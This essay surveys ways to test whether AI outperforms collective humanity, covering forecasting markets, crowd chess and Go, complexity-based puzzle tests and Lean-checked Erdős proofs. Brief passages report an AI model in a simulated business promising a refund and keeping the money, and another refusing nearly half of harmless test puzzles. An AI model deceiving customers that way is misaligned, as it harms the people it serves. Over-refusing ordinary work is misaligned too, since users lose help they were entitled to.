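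A percentage return depends on the size of the stake and the markets as well as the trader's ability. A trader with $35 can multiply it many times over in small markets where a large investor would quickly use up the opportunities. Alexander asked the developer whether he could do it again starting with $2 million. The developer said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money and similar systems were now competing for the rest.

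AI systems are also fast. A person might spend hours finding a mispriced contract and working out what it's worth, while a bot can bet on hundreds of markets a week. That speed can earn a system a lot of money even if its individual forecasts are no better than a careful person's. To measure forecasting skill separately from speed, testers could give people and AI systems the same questions and deadline, and score their probabilities instead of their profits.

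Dishonesty can also be profitable. In early 2026, when the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Opus 4.6 run a simulated vending-machine business, the model promised a customer a refund and then kept the money. Traders in prediction markets can profit by spreading false rumours or suppressing true reports. Alexander mentions rare cases in which bettors threatened journalists to stop them from publishing information that would have made the bettors lose. Account balances don't show how anyone earned the money, so a fair contest would need auditors. It would also need many accounts on each side, registered in advance with equal capital and equal risk limits, and would have to count the accounts that went bust.

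### Who is in the crowd, and what it forecasts

Even a clear win over these baselines would only show superiority to a small part of humanity. Metaculus's human team has ten members, and ForecastBench's has 39. Alexander's rough scale puts professional superforecasters at 35, the best forecasting team under ideal conditions at 40 to 50, and a perfect score at 100. Some of those figures are guesses, but they suggest that an organised group could do noticeably better than the Pros. Nobody has tried having thousands of experts work together on each question.

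The crowd is also becoming less human. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that AI traders are flooding Kalshi and Polymarket, and Preseen's other co-founder, Veniamin Veselovsky, expects AI to dominate such markets soon. Top human forecasters already use AI for research, so the Pros aren't a purely human baseline either. A system that forecasts better than the market can also hide its advantage by trading on it. If the price is 60 cents and the system correctly puts the chance at 70%, it will buy until the price is close to 70 cents. Anyone who then compares its forecast with the market price will find hardly any difference.

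People also write the questions and judge the outcomes. Alexander asked two AI forecasters for the chance that American respiratory infections would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system answered 7% and Preseen's 8.8%. A human superforecaster said 5% to 10%, depending on how one read the question. The agreement is encouraging, but nobody can score the answers until 2040, and by then people may disagree about what the question meant. Tournaments avoid the wait by asking about the next few months, so they are a poor test of forecasts over decades. Experiments can settle some scientific predictions much sooner, however.

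Questions about the effects of a choice are harder still. A government may want to know what would happen to crime if it cut police funding, but it will either make the cut or not, and no one will observe the alternative. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game about building civilisations, to get around this. Researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on many times. They can then compare an AI's forecasts with the range of outcomes, at least in the game.

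Both human and AI forecasters seem to be bad at predicting AI progress. Alexander writes that the top forecasters of both kinds have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. When people and AI make the same mistake, a contest between them can end in a tie even though both are far from the truth.

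Some forecasts also change what they predict. Lee and colleagues list self-fulfilling predictions among the risks of AI forecasting. If a trusted system announced that a bank had a 70% chance of failing within a month, customers might withdraw their money and bring the bank down. The system would get a good Brier score for a collapse it had helped cause. A warning about an epidemic could have the opposite effect, because people who believed it would take precautions and make the forecast look wrong. Organisers can prevent both by keeping forecasts secret until the questions resolve, but in a market, a large bet moves the price, which everyone can see.

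## Defeating large groups of people at chess and Go

The rules of chess and Go determine who wins, so neither game needs human judges. In chess a player wins by trapping the opponent's king, and in Go by surrounding more of the board. The result is clear even if the loser doesn't understand what went wrong. One player can also face a whole group, so past games provide part of the baseline for how well people play collectively.

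### One champion against a crowd

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the top-rated chess player, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. His opponents, called the World Team, played whichever move got the most votes, and each pair of moves took about two days. Another champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten a crowd of internet voters in 1996. The organisers feared this would happen again, so they recruited four strong young players to recommend moves before each vote and opened a discussion forum.

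One of the four, 15-year-old Irina Krush, soon became the team's organiser. She kept a tree of possible continuations and added other people's suggestions and refutations to it, so members could see what others had already worked out. Much stronger players, including a Russian grandmaster, started sending her ideas. Voters chose her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th.

Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had spent more time analysing this game than any other. A later exhaustive computer analysis proved that the position after move 50 was a draw with best play. The World made the losing mistake on move 54, when it voted to give up a pawn, as Krush and others on the forum had recommended. Étienne Bacrot, the highest-rated of the four advisers, had recommended a queen move that would have held the draw.

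The World's supporters checked their ideas with chess programs, so the contest wasn't purely human. The programs helped for much of the game, but their suggestions became worthless in the ending, which programs of the time played badly. Kasparov also had an advantage, because he consulted two other players and read the World's forum.

Magnus Carlsen drew his 2025 game against the World, a team of 143,000 people playing on Chess.com. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the game lasted six and a half weeks. *Announcing*, Chess.com's preview of the match, had predicted that Carlsen would "almost definitely" win, and "by a wide margin." In 2024, the former world champion Viswanathan Anand had beaten nearly 70,000 of the site's members.

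Magnus Carlsen and the crowd played Freestyle Chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, so memorised openings are of little use. The crowd had 24 hours to vote on each move. *Announcing Your Coaches For Magnus Carlsen Vs. The World* introduced five coaches, one of them a grandmaster, and promised regular analysis in the style of the 1999 match.

Chess.com's *Fair Play Policy* (2024) bans chess programs across the site. Nobody could watch every voter, but the votes suggest that many people obeyed. On move 5, 35% voted for a move that loses a piece, a mistake any decent program would have detected immediately. That move came within 700 votes of being chosen (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*).

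The headline number of participants also overstates the size of the crowd, because it includes anyone who voted even once. The players cast 508,000 votes over 32 moves, or about 16,000 per move, so only about one in nine participants voted on a typical move.

Dane Mattson, one of the coaches, described the voting in *Magnus Vs. The World Update*, which he wrote under the name Fischwitsch. Tempting moves often took an early lead, and the coaches and other members then had to talk people out of them. Later the team began agreeing on good replies before Carlsen moved, and voting for them early to attract more votes.

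On move 12 the crowd pushed a pawn against the coaches' advice. Mattson called it a tragic mistake, and Carlsen was happy to see it. Carlsen later realised that it was a good move, and a few moves afterwards his advantage was gone. The crowd may just have been lucky, since many members had been voting for that push over several moves. But grandmasters grading the move when it was played would probably have marked it down.

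### Votes and teams

Adding voters doesn't reliably make a crowd stronger. In 2002, readers of a Norwegian online newspaper played a similar match against Carlsen, who was eleven, and only drew.

Chess is hard for a crowd because one bad move can lose the game, even after thirty good ones. If a crowd has a 3% chance of a losing blunder on each move, it gets through 32 moves without one only about 38% of the time (0.97^32 ≈ 0.38). Voters can also start one plan and finish with another, which may be worse than following either one throughout.

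Discussion helps with both problems. A refutation in chess is usually much easier to follow than to find, so one strong member who spots it can convince thousands of others, provided they see it in time. Krush's tree made roughly this possible. The World's results fit this account, though they come from very few games. Karpov easily beat a crowd that had no such help, while the organised crowds reached a drawn position against Kasparov and drew with Carlsen. The best human baseline is therefore more likely to be a team that analyses together than a simple vote.

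AlphaGo, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, played a team of that kind in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017. Its opponents were Chen Yaoye, Mi Yuting, Shi Yue, Tang Weixing and Zhou Ruiyang, all world champions. They had two and a half hours plus overtime, and could try out variations on their own study board, according to the American Go Association's *AlphaGo Pair and Team Go wrap up* (2017). The team resigned after 254 moves. The International Go Federation's *Go summit in Wuzhen to keep going* reports that the five champions together hadn't created any chances.

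During the game, Ke Jie, then the world's top player, pointed out a move that AlphaGo could play. The other professionals watching with him teased him about the move until AlphaGo played it.

Five champions with a study board are a much stronger opponent than a crowd of amateurs, but they weren't necessarily the best team humanity could have assembled. The players treated the game as fun. Google (2017) reports that David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, said the day "wasn't really about winning or losing", and that Chen said the unfamiliar format required a lot of coordination. A team that had trained together for a year would have been a better test, but it would still have had a large gap to close, since AlphaGo beat Ke Jie 3–0 that week and had won 60 online games in a row against professionals a few months earlier.

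### What a rating lead means

A win shows which side was better on the day, but not by how much. Chess players measure this with Elo ratings, which rise after a better result than expected and fall after a worse one. If a player's rating is *d* points higher than the opponent's, the formula predicts

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For a 400-point lead, this gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91% of the points. For an 800-point lead, it gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 99%.

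| Rating lead | Expected share of the points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |
| 1,200 | 99.9% |

The formula also shows that a single game is weak evidence of relative strength. Carlsen's peak rating of 2,882, reached in 2014, is the highest of any human, according to FlowingData's *Magnus Carlsen chess match against the wisdom of crowds* (2025). A side rated 400 points below its opponent scores about 0.09 points per game on average, which it could do by drawing about 18% of its games and losing the rest. The World's draw is therefore compatible with the crowd being far weaker than Carlsen.

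Only differences between ratings matter, because adding the same constant to every rating leaves all the predictions unchanged, as *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) points out. One program plays Hex perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so that paper sets perfect play at zero and rates other players relative to it. Nobody has a perfect player for chess or full-size Go, so nobody knows how much better than the best programs a player could be.

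### Chains of games beyond human strength

Games against people stop being informative once a program is far ahead. Suppose a program wins all 100 games against a grandmaster. Assuming no draws, this would happen about 37% of the time if its true lead were 800 Elo points and about 90% of the time if it were 1,200, so the result is consistent with either lead. The Elo formula can't estimate the lead from this result, because no finite lead gives an expected score of 100%.

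Testers get around this with a chain of programs. Suppose program A scores 76% against the best human, which corresponds to a lead of 200 points. Program B then scores 76% against A, C does the same against B, and D against C. Adding up the four steps puts D 800 points above the human, although the two have never played each other. Each match is between players of similar strength, so each gives useful information.

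The result depends on the rating gaps between players adding up. If B scores 76% against A, and A scores 76% against the human, Elo predicts that B will score 91% against the human. In practice, B might score 80% or 98%. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) proves that Elo can fail even in some simple games where the stronger player always has the advantage.

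Random errors in a long chain partly cancel out, but errors in the same direction at every step add up. Each new program might be especially good at exploiting weaknesses that the previous program has and people don't. If that inflated each of the four steps by 50 points, D's true lead over the human would be 600 points instead of 800, and the human would score about 3% instead of 1%.

DeepMind said that the version of AlphaGo that played in Wuzhen was three stones stronger than the one that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, meaning the older version would need about three extra stones on the board to make an even game. That estimate came from games between the two versions, and AlphaGo's team cautioned that the advantage wouldn't carry over to top human players. When DeepMind later calculated ratings for its Go programs, it included the matches against human professionals because ratings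 from games between the programs alone came out unrealistically high.

The best chess programs are rated around 3,600 on ranking lists, more than 700 points above Carlsen's peak. They are certainly much stronger than he is, but the exact size of the gap means little, because their ratings come from games between programs and his comes from games between people.

Sometimes players cannot even be ranked in order, because who beats whom forms a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes research in which such cycles were most common among players of medium skill and rarer at the top, though they can still occur there. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any professional. He used a method that researchers had discovered by training another program to attack KataGo, and ordinary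 amateurs could beat that other program.

The human baseline also depends on how long people have to prepare and whether they can experiment on the program. The champions in Wuzhen had one afternoon, and people with months to prepare and a copy of AlphaGo might have found a weakness. But Pelrine's success depended on a computer search, so it doesn't show what people could do unaided.

Draws cause a different problem in chess. Most experts think that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and the strongest programs already draw most of their games against each other from the normal starting position. Suppose a perfect player wins 10% of its games against such a program and draws the rest. Its score is 55%, which corresponds to a lead of only 35 Elo points. If the program improves until the perfect player wins just 2%, the lead shrinks to 7 points. The perfect player can't win unless its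 opponent makes a mistake, however much further ahead it can see. Organisers of tournaments between programs therefore often start games from positions that favour one side, and each program plays both sides. Go mostly avoids the problem because the second player usually gets compensation that includes half a point, which prevents ties.

### Ability outside the rules

In Go, a machine has beaten a team of the world's best players, and nobody had to grade its moves. The evidence from team play in chess is less direct, because neither crowd played against a machine. But the best programs are so much stronger than Carlsen that a human team would have to be much stronger than its best member to match them, which seems unlikely.

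But AlphaGo could only play Go. Its success also depended on the game's rules, which specify every legal move and determine the result of every game. DeepMind's *AlphaGo's next move* (2017) describes how the program improved by playing millions of games against itself. Because of these rules, it needed no teacher and could practice far more than any person. Most human problems lack such rules. A government deciding how to reduce poverty, for example, has no complete list of possible actions, and it may not agree with its opponents about what would count as success.

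Some professionals could learn from moves they wouldn't have found. Shi Yue, a member of the losing team, said AlphaGo's games against itself were how he imagined "games from far in the future". After the games in Wuzhen, DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition and moved its researchers to problems such as finding new cures and materials. DeepMind left open whether AI systems would also discover important new knowledge in those fields.

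## Puzzles whose answers a computer can check

Unlike games, some puzzles need no opponent, only a way to check the answer. Anyone can confirm that 53 times 61 is 3,233. Finding those two numbers from 3,233 alone takes longer, because trying each prime number in turn takes sixteen divisions to reach 53.

The gap between the work of finding a number's factors and the work of checking them grows with the size of the number. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that RSA Laboratories made by multiplying two primes and published as a challenge. A laptop can check a proposed pair of factors in far less than a second, but finding them by trying the primes one by one would take more than 10^300 divisions. Mathematicians know much faster methods, and in 2020 a team used them to factor a 250-digit number, which took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on one processor core. Nobody has published the factors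 of RSA-2048.

Factoring large numbers has an unusually good human baseline, because specialists have had decades and strong incentives to find a shortcut. RSA Laboratories once offered $200,000 for the factors of RSA-2048, and numbers of this kind protect much of the world's encrypted traffic.

### Finding and checking

Computer scientists describe the gap between solving a puzzle and checking its answer with a class of problems called NP. A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If that power is 2, doubling the length makes the check take up to about four times as long. "Does 3,233 have a factor between 2 and 60?" is in NP, and 53 proves that the answer is yes. Someone who could answer questions like this quickly could also find the factor quickly by narrowing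 the range.

Another class, P, contains the questions that a computer can answer from scratch within such a limit. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems outside P, but nobody has proved it. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard either, and it might be easy even if P and NP differ, because it doesn't seem to be among the hardest problems in NP.

A good method can make a search disappear. The number 3,233 is 16 less than 57², and 16 is 4², so

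3,233 = 57² − 4² = (57 − 4)(57 + 4) = 53 × 61

This works quickly only because the two factors are close together. There may also be a shortcut for numbers like RSA-2048 that no one has noticed.

### How to pass without being intelligent

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a method for factoring large numbers on a quantum computer. To factor 15, for example, the method can use the remainders from dividing the powers of 7 by 15, which are 7, 4, 13, 1 and then the same four again. The pattern repeats every four steps, so the next step is to raise 7 to half of four, which gives 7², or 49. The numbers on either side of 49, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5 with 15, respectively. For a 617-digit number, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find, but a large enough quantum computer could find it quickly.

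A laboratory that built this machine could factor RSA-2048 by following an algorithm that is more than thirty years old. That would be a major engineering achievement, but it wouldn't show that the machine was intelligent. In principle, enough ordinary computing power could also factor the number. Testers could reduce this problem by requiring the system to factor it on one ordinary laptop in an hour. A system that passed would probably have found a method that every mathematician had missed.

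A person can also know a number's factors without finding them, by multiplying two primes to make the number. RSA Laboratories said it destroyed the hard drive of the computer that generated its challenge numbers. But if the contestant chooses the number, a correct answer is no evidence of skill at factoring.

A failure is also hard to interpret. If no fast method exists, a superintelligence with a laptop would fail like everyone else. Testers could use numbers of increasing length to get a graded score, but the grades would mostly measure computing power. Some researchers have instead tried to grade puzzles by the complexity of the rule the solver must discover.

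### A formula for intelligence

The best-known attempt to define intelligence this way is the Legg-Hutter measure. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn that into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its score. An environment μ is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game. The set E contains every environment whose behaviour a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the complexity of μ in bits, and each extra bit halves an environment's weight.

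Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, would score very low on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, because chess is only one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. Legg and Hutter weren't sure how well a person would do, but they suggested that people might not score much higher than some learning programs, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from the senses.

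K stands for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it. A long string of coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string can print it.

No general method can compute an object's Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A short program proves that K is low, but finding the exact value means ruling out every shorter program. Some of those programs run for a very long time, and no general procedure can determine whether they will ever stop. People can keep looking for shorter programs, but they can't know in general whether they have found the shortest. The full universal intelligence score also requires testing the agent in infinitely many environments. Legg and Veness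 therefore had to approximate the measure to build a test from it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

The weights also depend on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. Intelligence tests treat 10 as correct because its rule is simpler. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to measure decisions across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The objection applies to every test that asks for the next term of a sequence, because the given terms alone never determine it.

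### Counting time as well as length

The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a version of complexity that also counts how long the program runs:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of ℓ(p) + log₂ τ(p) over all programs p that produce x

where ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits and τ(p) is the number of steps it takes. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps costs 20 + 10 = 30 bits. A 25-bit program that does the same job in four steps costs only 27, so it wins.

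Kt is computable because it counts a program's running time as well as its length. Once someone has found a program that scores 27 bits, any better program must be shorter than 27 bits and must finish within a known number of steps. That leaves a finite, though possibly enormous, number of programs to try.

Kt also measures the difficulty of a search. Levin described a blind search that tries all programs in parallel and gives more time to the shorter ones. It finds a program of length ℓ and running time τ after roughly 2^ℓ × τ steps. The logarithm of that number is ℓ + log₂ τ, the same quantity as in the formula for Kt, so each extra bit of Kt doubles the work of the search.

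### The C-test and its successor

In an inverse problem, such as finding the rule behind a sequence, the solver sees the data and has to work back to what produced them. The rule is hard to find but easy to check by running it and comparing its output with the data. In 1998 José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used this to build the C-test. They generated each series of letters with a program in a very simple computer language and set the difficulty by the length of the shortest such program.

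They also rejected ambiguous items. In the sequence a, b, b, c, c, for example, the next letter is c if the first letter appears once, the second twice and the third three times, but d if a appears once and every other letter twice. The two rules are about equally simple, so neither answer is clearly right.

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) replaces the simple computer language with English and the simple computer with a language model. The "programs" are descriptions such as "the kings and queens of England". A description's length in bits depends on the probability the model assigns to each word. A word with probability 1/8 adds 3 bits, because 2³ = 8, and a less probable word adds more.

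To build the test, Google's model Gemini 3.6 Flash first generates rules that combine facts with operations such as reversing or interleaving. One rule interleaves Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week, which gives "1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday" and so on. The model then runs each rule several times, and the item is kept only if every run produces the same sequence.

Next, the model searches for rival rules that fit the terms shown but continue differently. The test requires every rival to be at least 20.6 bits longer than the intended rule, roughly the length of an exception such as "but the sixth term is different". Without this margin, a solver could justify almost any answer by adding one. The shortest description of the Michelin rule is 131.5 bits long. If the solver sees only five terms, a rule that repeats them forever takes 138.9 bits, so the item fails.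 With 13 terms shown, the shortest rival takes 165 bits and the item passes.

A much smaller model, Qwen3-14B, then certifies the item. It receives the 13 terms and tries to continue the sequence with the help of a hint. It failed without a hint. It also failed with the hint "basic tastes", because the 13 terms show only four tastes and it went back to "sweet" after the fourth. With "5 basic tastes", it included umami and got the next 20 terms right. That hint contributes 31.6 bits to the item's difficulty, and the 1,184 tokens (word fragments) that the model wrote while working add log₂ 1,184, or 10.2 bits, for a total of 41.8 bits.

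A weak examiner can set questions for a stronger contestant if it is given a description of the rule behind each sequence. The examiner, Qwen3-14B, only has to follow the description, not find the rule itself. The contestant sees the same terms without the description and has to give the next five.

### What twelve models could do

Of the 151 items that Gemini generated, 107 gave consistent sequences, 71 of those had no close rival, and Qwen3-14B certified 51. Hernández-Orallo gave them to twelve models, three times each. Four examples show the range:

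| Item | Difficulty (bits) | Correct attempts out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Michelin stars, tastes and days | 41.8 | 14 |
| Month names reversed, cut to three letters and numbered | 50.3 | 21 |
| Chemical elements chosen by doubling two numbers | 200.7 | 6 |
| Snooker balls with a six-step calculation | 302.9 | 0 |

The pipeline rated the difficulty of all 51 items without using anyone's success rate, and the items it rated harder were solved less often (correlation −0.79, 95% confidence interval −0.87 to −0.67). But the length of the original rule in characters, a much cruder measure, had a correlation of −0.68 with success, so the result only modestly supports the theory behind measuring difficulty in bits.

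The strongest of the twelve models was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The curve fitted to its results falls below a one-in-three chance of success at 190 bits, and the hardest certified item is at 380. This leaves a range of about 190 bits in which a better system could outperform it. However, the range holds only ten items, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of them on most of its attempts. With so few items, its true success rate there could be anywhere from 3% to 56%, so the lower end of the range is uncertain. On seven of the ten items, none of the six strongest models succeeded in most of its attempts.

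Some failures had nothing to do with ability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused 100 of 213 requests, perhaps because the strange sequences looked like attempts to get around its safety rules. Hernández-Orallo therefore used a version that passes refused requests to another Anthropic model, so part of Fable's score comes from that model. Gemini 3.6 Flash also marked the answers, and it once gave full marks to a wrong one. A program that compared the five terms with the answer key would have avoided this error.

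The answer key could also be wrong. Gemini proposes about six rival rules at each length, and the procedure adds three simple kinds of its own, but a much better solver might find a simpler rule that Gemini missed. The solver's answer would then count as an error, and this is the kind of mistake in the key that matters most when testing for superintelligence.

### SuperARC

*SuperARC*, published by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues in Nature Communications in June 2026, describes a rival test of the same name, based on similar theory. They estimate the complexity of short sequences by running a very large number of small programs and recording their output. Models taking the test must predict the next digits of a sequence, or write a formula or program that generates it.

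Language models seemed to do poorly on the test. King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025) reports that they mostly gave "print" solutions, which are programs that contain the whole sequence and print it, and that newer versions sometimes did worse than older ones. The models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others from that period, so these results are weak evidence about current systems.

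Hernández-Orallo objects that SuperARC uses a fixed set of mostly binary sequences and doesn't exclude rival continuations. He also thinks it is unsurprising, in so narrow a test, that models give "print" solutions, which simply print the sequence. He has a competing test to promote, but his point about "print" solutions has some merit. For a short sequence such as 01101, printing the digits may well be the shortest program, in which case a model that does so has found the best answer.

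The two tests also differ in how much they rely on human knowledge. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues want a measure that doesn't depend on human culture, so that a model can't succeed by remembering what people wrote. Hernández-Orallo's sequences require facts about Michelin stars and snooker, and he acknowledges a bias towards English and Western culture. SuperARC avoids that bias, but members of the team behind it helped develop the method it uses as its reference standard. In the team's comparison, a hybrid system based on the same principles outperformed the specialised prediction models. An independent team would need to repeat the comparison with current models.

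### An exam that AI writes for humanity

In these tests, people or their programs still set the questions. The February 2026 essay *Measuring ASI* proposes that the AI test humanity instead. The AI must write questions that human experts can't answer even with their usual tools, and it must have answers that people can easily verify.

The essay tests two models on this task. Gemini 3.1 Pro composed a 20-word sentence about AI and challenged people to find it from the first letters of its words, its total Scrabble value and the sum of its character codes. Many other sentences might fit the same clues, so a valid answer might not match Gemini's. Gemini's own sentence doesn't fit them, because it starts with a capital M, which makes the character codes add up to 14,016 instead of the required 14,048.

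Claude Opus 4.6 wrote five questions, one of which asked for the rule behind a list of ten words. The first word, "anchor", didn't fit the rule Opus gave as the answer. Opus admitted that it couldn't reliably write its own answer key and that its exam had failed.

Both models had relied mainly on hiding something they had chosen themselves, as in twenty questions. The author therefore added a requirement that the AI must be able to solve its own exam without the key. A reader suggested that a different AI, or a new copy of the same one, should have to solve it, and proposed factoring a number the size of RSA-2048. An AI could then no longer pass by multiplying two secret primes, because the solver would have to find them.

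The rule still leaves a loophole. The system could choose two primes with a hidden relationship, such as 53 and 61, which are close together, and a copy that thinks the same way might guess where to look. The essay's example, a proof of an open conjecture, would be harder to fake, especially if a program could check the proof.

The proposal also requires evidence that people can't answer the questions. This evidence is easier to find for old problems that many experts have tried to solve than for new ones.

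### What a high difficulty rating is worth

The difficulty ratings in Hernández-Orallo's test are upper bounds, because the procedure can miss a hint that takes fewer bits. For the reversed months, the hint it found with the fewest bits was "Month names reversed". "Months spelled backwards" takes slightly fewer and might well have worked too, but the procedure never tried it. The rating would then be only a couple of bits too high, but other errors could be much larger. The same item is rated at 50 bits with Qwen3-14B as the examiner, 114 with a smaller Qwen model and 128 with Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. The choice of examiner hardly changes the ranking of the twelve models, so the test is more reliable for comparing models than for rating a single item.

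This uncertainty complicates a test of superintelligence. A low rating shows that an item has an easy solution, but a high rating may only mean that nobody has found one yet. For example, the rating of the item about chemical elements reflects the full rule, but the 60 terms shown include blocks that appear twice, so a contestant who noticed the repetition could give the next five terms without understanding anything else.

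Hernández-Orallo didn't test any people, so there is no collective human baseline. A large group might do very well, because the answers can be checked and only one member would have to find the rule. The members could also divide up the possibilities and write programs to search them. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues don't necessarily expect people to do well on SuperARC, though. Until somebody pays a strong team to spend months on the hardest items, solving them will show only that a system is better than other models.

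We also don't know how far skill at these puzzles carries over to other work. Ten of the twelve models have scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many other tests, and those scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' ability on the sequences. That is encouraging, but nobody had trained these models specifically for this test. Because the items are easy to generate, a developer could produce a million of them to train a model on. Even if the test used new items, so that the model couldn't have memorised the answers, it could still become a specialist, as AlphaGo was at Go.

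The hardest items may also be hard in the wrong way, because they take a lot of search but no new idea. For the fourth snooker ball, brown, the solver has to multiply 4 by the ball's value of 4, square the result to get 256, add the digits to get 13, add 4 to get 17 and, because 17 is odd, reverse its digits to get 71. An even number would be halved instead. The operations are all familiar, but the chain is arbitrary. Important scientific discoveries are often short rules that depend on a concept nobody had thought of. A test whose rules all come from Gemini 3.6 Flash can't easily require a concept like that.

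## Solving open mathematical problems with machine-checked proofs

Some open problems in mathematics probably require a concept that nobody has thought of. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes an interview in which the mathematician Terence Tao gave this as part of the reason his colleagues prize the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, in 1859. Generations of leading mathematicians failed to prove it, although a proof would have made any of them famous and, since 2000, eligible for a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

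An old open problem already has a collective human baseline, because people have worked on it for a long time and published partial results without solving it. Until recently, only experts could judge whether a new proof was right. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, can now do much of that work.

### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians write proofs for one another. They leave out steps that a colleague can fill in, and sometimes a missing step turns out to be wrong. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, the author can't leave anything out. Here is a Lean proof that for every whole number there is a larger one:

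```
theorem exists_larger (n : ℕ) : ∃ m, m > n :=
  ⟨n + 1, Nat.lt_add_one n⟩
```

The part before `:=` is the statement that for any natural number *n* (a whole number from 0 up), there is some *m* greater than *n*. The part after it is the proof, which uses *n* + 1 as *m* and cites an earlier theorem that *n* is less than *n* + 1. If the proof used *n* itself as *m*, Lean would reject it, because the cited theorem doesn't show that *n* is greater than *n*.

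A small part of Lean, the kernel, makes the final check of a proof using a few basic rules of logic. Mathematicians and AI systems can use any software they like to find a proof, because the kernel still has to accept it. A bug in the kernel could let a false theorem through. Lean has had bugs, so programmers have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a mistake in one version is unlikely to be in the others too.

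Formal proofs can be far longer than the human versions. Mathematicians call the ratio of the two lengths the "de Bruijn factor" (Computational Complexity blog, 2026). In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the written proof took 18 pages and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. The written proof cited a deep theorem that Lean's shared library, Mathlib, didn't contain, so the formal version had to derive it from scratch.

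### Sixty-eight open problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists 1,217 problems posed by Erdős, who died in 1996. Of these, 652 were open in August 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests AI systems on 68 open conjectures from the site. Bloom picked the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting, and included only problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person found it.

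The system under test has to prove each conjecture or its negation in Lean. It works without human help or internet access, but it has a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. It gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of 72 hours and $300 of computing.

Earlier tests of this kind used only problems whose solution is an object that a program can check, such as a graph or a formula. Most open problems require a proof of a general statement. Problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that in a set of *n* numbers the largest is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Mathematicians had found sets in which the largest number was about 22% of 2^n. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture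 by proving that the largest number can fall below any fixed fraction of 2^n if *n* is large enough. The proof doesn't show how large *n* must be, so it supplies no set whose sums a program could compare, and the program can check only the proof itself.

Of the five models in the fixed-budget run, only a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved anything. It resolved two conjectures, or 3%. It also disproved problem 1, but that cost $405, so it didn't count. Adamczewski and Bloom's further attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups, brought the total to five:

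| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the fixed-budget run. The researchers also made 172 attempts at 56 of the other 63 conjectures, between two and five at each, and none succeeded. The model solved two of the problems every time and failed every time on most of the others, so luck seems to have played a fairly small part.

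The list has shrunk quickly since then. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks solutions from any source, counted 17 problems solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a mass release of proofs by OpenAI that month.

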